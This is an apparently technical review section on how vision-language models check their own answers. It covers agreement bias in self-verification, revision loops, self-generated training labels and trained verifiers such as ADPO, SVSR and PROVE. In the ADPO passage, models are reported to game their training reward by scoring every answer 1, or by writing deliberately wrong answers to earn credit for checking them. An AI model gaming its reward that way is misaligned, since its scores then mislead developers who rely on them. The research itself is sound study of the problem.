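A written solution to a geometry problem may depend on a claim about the figure, such as "the radius is 2". If that claim is wrong, the answer can be wrong even if every later step follows correctly. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates the visual claim from the reasoning that uses it.

The model that solves the problem has to state the visual claim behind each step. A separately trained model reads the image and the question once and extracts a list of facts, including lengths, angles and how the parts fit together. A program then gives each claim a support score p between 0 and 1, depending on how well it matches these facts. For M claims, the reliability of the whole solution is

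r = exp[(1/M) Σ log(ε + pⱼ)],

where ε is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. This is close to a geometric mean, so one bad claim has a large effect. If three claims have a score of 0.9 and a fourth has 0.01, r is about 0.29, while an ordinary average would be 0.68. When r is low, the method moves the scores of all steps that depend on the image towards zero, which is neutral.

Wang and colleagues added the method to six existing judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini. The judges labeled each step in a solution as correct or incorrect. Their macro-F1 score, which averages performance on correct and incorrect steps, rose by 0.7 to 6.9 points out of 100.

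The gains may come from the extracted facts, which the judges also received in their prompts, rather than from the reliability formula. The formula multiplies a step's score by a positive number, so it can shrink the score but not change its sign. If a step counts as correct whenever its score is above zero, the formula can't change any verdict, and the whole gain must come from the facts.

Wang and colleagues also corrupted the extracted facts, and performance fell steadily as the corruption increased, so the accuracy of the facts mattered. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' coordinate experiment, where verifiers improved when they received the one measurement that determined the answer.

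### A different model as verifier

A different model may not share the generator's visual mistakes. However, in the first version of Jin and colleagues' paper, checks by other models lowered the overall error rate by only 2% to 5%, although they lowered false acceptance by about 12% to 20%.

If these are percentage points, the 16-point drop in false acceptance would by itself lower the error rate by about 9 points, because about 59% of candidates were wrong. The error rate fell by only 3 or 4 points, so the new verifiers must also have rejected more of the correct answers, by roughly 14 points. Balanced accuracy would then have risen by only about one point.

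The later experiment with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers suggests a somewhat larger benefit. Models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when the answers were wrong, so replacing a self-check with another model's check would raise balanced accuracy by half that, about 3.5 points.

The benefit also depends on the new verifier's training. Jin and colleagues replaced general-purpose verifiers with medical models of the same size from related families. For differential diagnosis, false acceptance fell by 21 points when Lingshu checked Qwen's answers, and by 41 points when MedGemma checked Gemma's. For questions about location and type of scan, it fell by only 8 to 14 points and stayed above 70%. Medical training apparently helps a verifier more with rejecting implausible diagnoses than with judging where something is.

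### How much inattention can explain

The attempted fixes give little support to the idea that models accept wrong answers mainly because they generally pay too little attention to the image. Boosting the visual signal made the medical verifiers stricter but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Self-Grounded Verification improved that ability, at least for agents, without prompting the model to look more closely at the images.

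The results better fit a narrower version of the idea, that a verifier may use the image but fail to examine the detail that decides the question. MirageCheck's Measure step requires a specific observation, which may work because the model then looks for something it would otherwise have missed. Researchers could test this by giving Measure a wrong or blank image and leaving the other steps unchanged. If MirageCheck still improved the verdicts, the gain would have to come from how it compares the answers rather than from what the model observes.

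Even this version can't explain all the errors. Some verifiers gave wrong verdicts even though the deciding coordinate was in their prompt, and models that answered the question again from the image usually repeated their mistake. Looking in the right place helps only if the model can also read what is there and draw the right conclusion from it.

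## What happens when self-checks are used as feedback or training signal

When a model accepts a wrong answer in a single self-check, that one error remains. If the model then uses the verdict to decide whether to revise the answer, accepting it makes the model more likely to keep the error. If developers train the model on answers that pass the check, it learns to give such wrong answers more often.

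### One wrong answer in a feedback loop

Jin and colleagues tested a feedback loop in both versions of *Verification Mirage*. The model first answers a question as the generator. It then acts as the verifier, checking the answer in a fresh context and writing a verdict with an explanation. The generator receives its previous answer, the verdict and the explanation, with an instruction to look at the image again and correct its answer. The verifier then judges the new answer.

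For the photograph of four people and a coat on a chair, the loop might go like this:

1. The generator answers "five".
2. The verifier accepts this and explains that five people are sitting around a table.
3. The generator reads that its answer was correct, reads the explanation, and answers "five" again.
4. The verifier doesn't remember its first verdict, but it receives the same image and the same candidate, so it will probably accept "five" again.

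No new information about the photograph enters the loop. A rejection in step 2 would at least have prompted the generator to try again, but it might well have repeated the mistake, as the models usually did when they answered from scratch without the candidate answer.

The revision prompt is also odd because it asks for a "corrected answer" whatever the verdict was, so a model gets the same request whether its answer was right or wrong.

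### How many errors the loop corrected

The loop in the first version of the paper had four revision turns and covered 25 combinations of model and dataset. Depending on the question type, 69.5% to 87.1% of initially wrong answers ended up accepted but still wrong. Only 2.2% to 3.8% ended up right.

Jin and colleagues also report that agreement bias accumulated over the turns, with the largest rise, 11.5 points, on quantitative questions. In the revised version, the cumulative measure is the share of initially wrong answers for which the verifier has accepted a wrong answer at least once. This share cannot fall, and each check is another chance for it to rise. If the first version used the same measure, the larger rise on quantitative questions may just mean that agreement bias started lower on them, as it did in single checks.

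The revised version found the same pattern in 6,000 runs, 200 for each of 30 combinations of model and dataset. After five turns, the verifier had accepted a wrong answer at least once in 87.7% of the initially wrong cases. Single checks accepted 71% of wrong answers on average, so five independent checks at that rate would have raised the figure to 99.8%. The verifiers seem to have mostly repeated their earlier verdicts rather than become more lenient.

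### Why accuracy fell

Accuracy in these runs fell from 41.20% to 38.58%, so some right answers must have become wrong. False acceptance can't explain this drop, since a wrong answer that stays wrong doesn't lower accuracy. It can explain why accuracy didn't rise.

If π is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the loop corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils, then

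change in accuracy = (1 − π)c − πb.

Here π is 0.412, and c ranges from 1.5% to 5.9%, depending on the dataset. The loop must therefore have turned between about 8% and 15% of the right answers into wrong ones. False rejections are a likely cause, together with a prompt that always asks for a correction.

Jin and colleagues then repeated the loop with MirageCheck, which withdraws an acceptance unless a specific observation from the image supports the answer. The table compares each model's final accuracy, averaged over the five datasets, with its false rejection rate in ordinary single checks.

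| Model | False rejection rate, single check | Final accuracy, ordinary checks | Final accuracy, MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 36.0% | 30.5% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.7% | 35.6% | 43.8% |
| Lingshu-7B | 19.8% | 43.5% | 46.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 16.9% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6.7% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 2.8% | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| Average | 18.6% | 38.6% | 41.3% |

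The three models that most often rejected right answers account for over 90% of the difference between the two loops. This supports the idea that ordinary checks lowered accuracy by rejecting right answers. With MirageCheck, the loop avoided that loss but barely improved accuracy, which ended at an average of 41.27%, about four more right answers in 6,000 than before the loop began.

It isn't clear how MirageCheck prevented the loss. In single checks it rejected about 38% of right answers, twice as many as the ordinary check, so the model should have replaced more of them with wrong ones. The results for Phi-4 are also hard to reconcile. MirageCheck accepted 37.6% of Phi-4's wrong answers in single checks, but in the loop it accepted a wrong answer at least once in only 0.8% to 2.9% of the initially wrong cases. Five checks can't accept fewer answers than the first check alone, and a different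 sample of questions is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Perhaps the check in the loop often returned no usable verdict and the model kept its answer, which would also have protected right answers.

The object-labelling loop of Liao and colleagues did better, but its verifier received a cropped or marked image.

### When verdicts become training labels

Some developers let a vision-language model write its own training questions. The model receives unlabeled images, asks questions about them and answers each question several times. The developers use the most frequent answer as the label or ask a model to judge which answer is right. They then train the vision-language model to give that answer. Researchers call such models self-evolving.

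A wrong label does more harm in training than in a filter, because training rewards the error and penalises the right answer. If a picture contains one mug but the model answers "two" in three of five samples, majority voting trains it to answer "two".

Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, had people check the labels for 500 generated questions. They compared majority voting and a model judge with their own method, VQS, which computes answers with a program. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

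| Source of the label | Questions kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Right labels, out of 500 questions | Wrong labels, out of 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 23.6% | 351 | 109 |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 17.8% | 373 | 81 |
| VQS | 76.0% | 5.6% | 359 | 21 |

VQS kept fewer questions than the other methods but about as many with correct labels, so the extra questions it dropped mostly had wrong labels.

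The problem can grow as training continues. Heakl and colleagues cite a self-evolving model called VisPlay, whose label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. Its question writer also got stronger, so harder questions may explain part of the decline.

### Computing the answer with a program

In VQS, the model first turns an image into a structured record, which lists the objects in a photograph with their attributes, positions and relations, or the plotted values in a chart. A fixed program then writes a question from the record and computes the answer, for example by counting the mugs. The same model checks each fact the program used, one short claim at a time, and VQS drops the question if any claim fails.

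VQS also has a "blind gate", which removes questions that don't need the image. The model tries to answer each question four times without the image, and VQS drops the question if more than half of these answers match the computed one. The gate doesn't test whether the model uses the image when it checks the claims.

Heakl and colleagues tested the checker on 247 claims that they had made false by changing a number or a label. The 2-billion-parameter checker wrongly accepted only 1.2% of them, so it wasn't approving everything. But it seems to have missed many more of the model's own mistakes. It accepted 94.4% of 1,170 claims from the model's own records, while human raters found at most 87.6% of such claims correct. If the samples are comparable, at least 12.4% of the 1,170 claims were wrong. The checker rejected only 5.6% of them, so even if every claim it rejected was wrong, it would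 have accepted at least about 55% of the wrong ones.

This estimate is much closer to the false acceptance rates in medical self-checks than to 1.2%. Invented errors are therefore a poor substitute for a model's own errors when testing a self-check. Diagrams seem to be the weakest area. At least two of four other models rejected 26.7% of the diagram arrows that the checker accepted, compared with 8.3% of the chart values and none of the claims that an object exists.

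Training on VQS questions raised Qwen3-VL's average over ten benchmarks by 3.2 points for the 2-billion-parameter version and 2.4 points for the 8-billion one. The model's verdicts contributed only part of the gain, since the smaller model's average was 1.5 points lower without the fact-check. Heakl and colleagues also used the verdicts to choose which of four records to train the record-writing model on, but the final average was only 0.9 points higher than when they chose at random.

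For counts, the fact-check has the same limit as checking boxes one by one, because it doesn't look for a person the record left out.

### Training the model to judge its own answers

Developers can train a model to be a better verifier, but simply rewarding it for correct verdicts can make it approve answers too readily. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an answer and then score it from 0 to 1. Most of the answers were right, so a high score usually earned the reward. Within 17 training steps, the model gave nearly every answer a score of 1.

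Their method, ADPO, rewards the order of the scores instead. The model answers the same question eight times, and the trainer compares right answers with wrong ones using reference answers. The reward for the score sᵢ of answer i is

(1/|Cᵢ|) Σ 1[(sᵢ − sⱼ)(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) > 0], summed over all j in Cᵢ,

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Cᵢ contains the answers whose R differs from that of answer i. Suppose a right answer scores 0.7 and the three wrong ones score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The right answer beats two of the three, so its score earns a reward of 2/3. Giving every answer a 1 earns nothing.

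When Qiu and colleagues added this reward to the one for right answers, the model learned to write an obviously wrong answer and give it a low score, which earned credit for good checking. ADPO prevents this by applying each reward only to the part of the output it concerns.

The scores improved much more on some tasks than on others. On tasks where the model operates a phone from screenshots, a right answer outscored a wrong one 72.7% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with only 52.2% on MathVista. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 34.1%, which matches a comparison with the version trained on the combined reward rather than the untrained model.

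On MathVista, choosing among eight answers by score still raised accuracy, from 62.4% with one answer to 65.0%, compared with 64.0% for a majority vote. But when the same model scored eight answers from a model trained without ADPO, accuracy was 60.5%, below the 62.2% that the other model reached with a single answer. A verifier that compared answers with the figure should have helped in that case too, so the scores may partly reflect how the model's own reasoning went. On the phone tasks, the scores did help with other models' answers. Qiu and colleagues didn't test the scores with the image removed or replaced, so it isn't known how much the scores depend on the image.

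### Learning from a teacher or from the model's own verdicts

A stronger model can also judge the quality of a self-check. In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning in which the model checks and corrects its own steps. They started with 5,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote. The model then produced several solutions to each question. A teacher model ranked them, considering whether the final answer was right and whether the checks were accurate and useful, and training favoured the better solutions.

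| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on its own steps | 39.9% | 69.2% |
| Errors it detected | 48.2% | 69.2% |
| Wrong answers it corrected | 10.2% | 23.1% |
| Right answers it spoiled | 1.2% | 2.9% |

If the first two rows cover the same steps, balanced accuracy after training was about 69%. The untrained model's results are less informative. Its accuracy was 39.9% and it detected 48.2% of errors, so it approved fewer than 40% of its correct steps. This would put it below chance, perhaps more because the output format was unfamiliar than because its judgement was poor.

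Qian and colleagues also compared two ways of checking. Solving the problem again was more accurate overall but strongly biased towards confirming the answer. Assuming the answer was right and looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. They attribute the bias to earlier reasoning. That explanation fits the results for in-line self-checks after an image swap. Their main experiments measure verdicts and final answers with the image in place, so they don't show whether the better verdicts came from the image or from better checks of the written reasoning.

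Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, trained a verifier without a teacher. Their method, PROVE, starts from images with correct captions and uses one model in three roles. The model first changes an object, attribute, count or relation in the caption, for example from "four people" to "five people". As verifier, it then judges the altered caption and explains what is wrong. Finally, it repairs the caption and judges the repaired version.

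A single model alters captions, repairs them and verifies them. It earns a reward for an alteration if it accepts the altered caption or rejects the repaired one. It earns a reward for a repair if it accepts the repaired caption, and a larger one if its verdict changed. It earns no direct reward for a correct verdict, so its verification improves only because the three roles share parameters. Its mistakes as verifier also affect the rewards. If it accepts "five people" for a photograph of four, it earns a reward for the alteration, and it can also earn one for a repair that leaves the caption wrong.

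Even so, the verifier improved. For Qwen3.5-2B, average accuracy over four sets of image-caption tests rose from 83.2% to 86.9%, with the largest gain, 7.3 points, on a test of attributes and relations. Huang and colleagues also report better sensitivity to fine visual details. These results are indirect evidence that the verifier uses the image, since scores can also rise if the model gets better at spotting captions that sound unnatural. The captions also came from a dataset rather than from the model, so the results don't show that PROVE makes a model better at finding its own errors.

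### What to measure before relying on a self-check

Developers who want to rely on self-checks should test them on questions from their own application that have known answers. They should measure the false acceptance rate separately for each type of question, using the model's own wrong answers. With 100 wrong answers and a true rate of about 70%, the estimate will usually be within 9 percentage points of the true rate. A model that is right 90% of the time has to answer about 1,000 questions of each type to produce 100 wrong answers. Developers also need right answers to measure false rejections.

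Developers can test whether the verdicts depend on the image by swapping in another image for which the correct verdict is known. For counts, they could use a photograph of four people and a version edited to show five, and have the model check both numbers against each image, as in the example of the altered logo. Running each check twice with the same image would show how many verdicts change by chance. A blind gate like the one in VQS is also useful here.

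The final comparison should cover methods that work without an answer key, such as keeping the first answer, taking a majority vote, letting the verifier choose or using the last answer from a loop. In Tripathy and Krishnan's experiment, the best of three boxes looked like an improvement only because the answer key was used to pick it. Giving each method the same number of model calls also makes the comparison fairer, since extra answers can help even without a verifier.

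Developers evaluating a loop should count the right answers it spoils as well as the wrong ones it corrects. By the formula above, accuracy rises only if b is less than c(1 − π)/π. If the model starts at 90% accuracy and the loop corrects 5% of its errors, accuracy falls when the loop spoils more than about 0.6% of the right answers.
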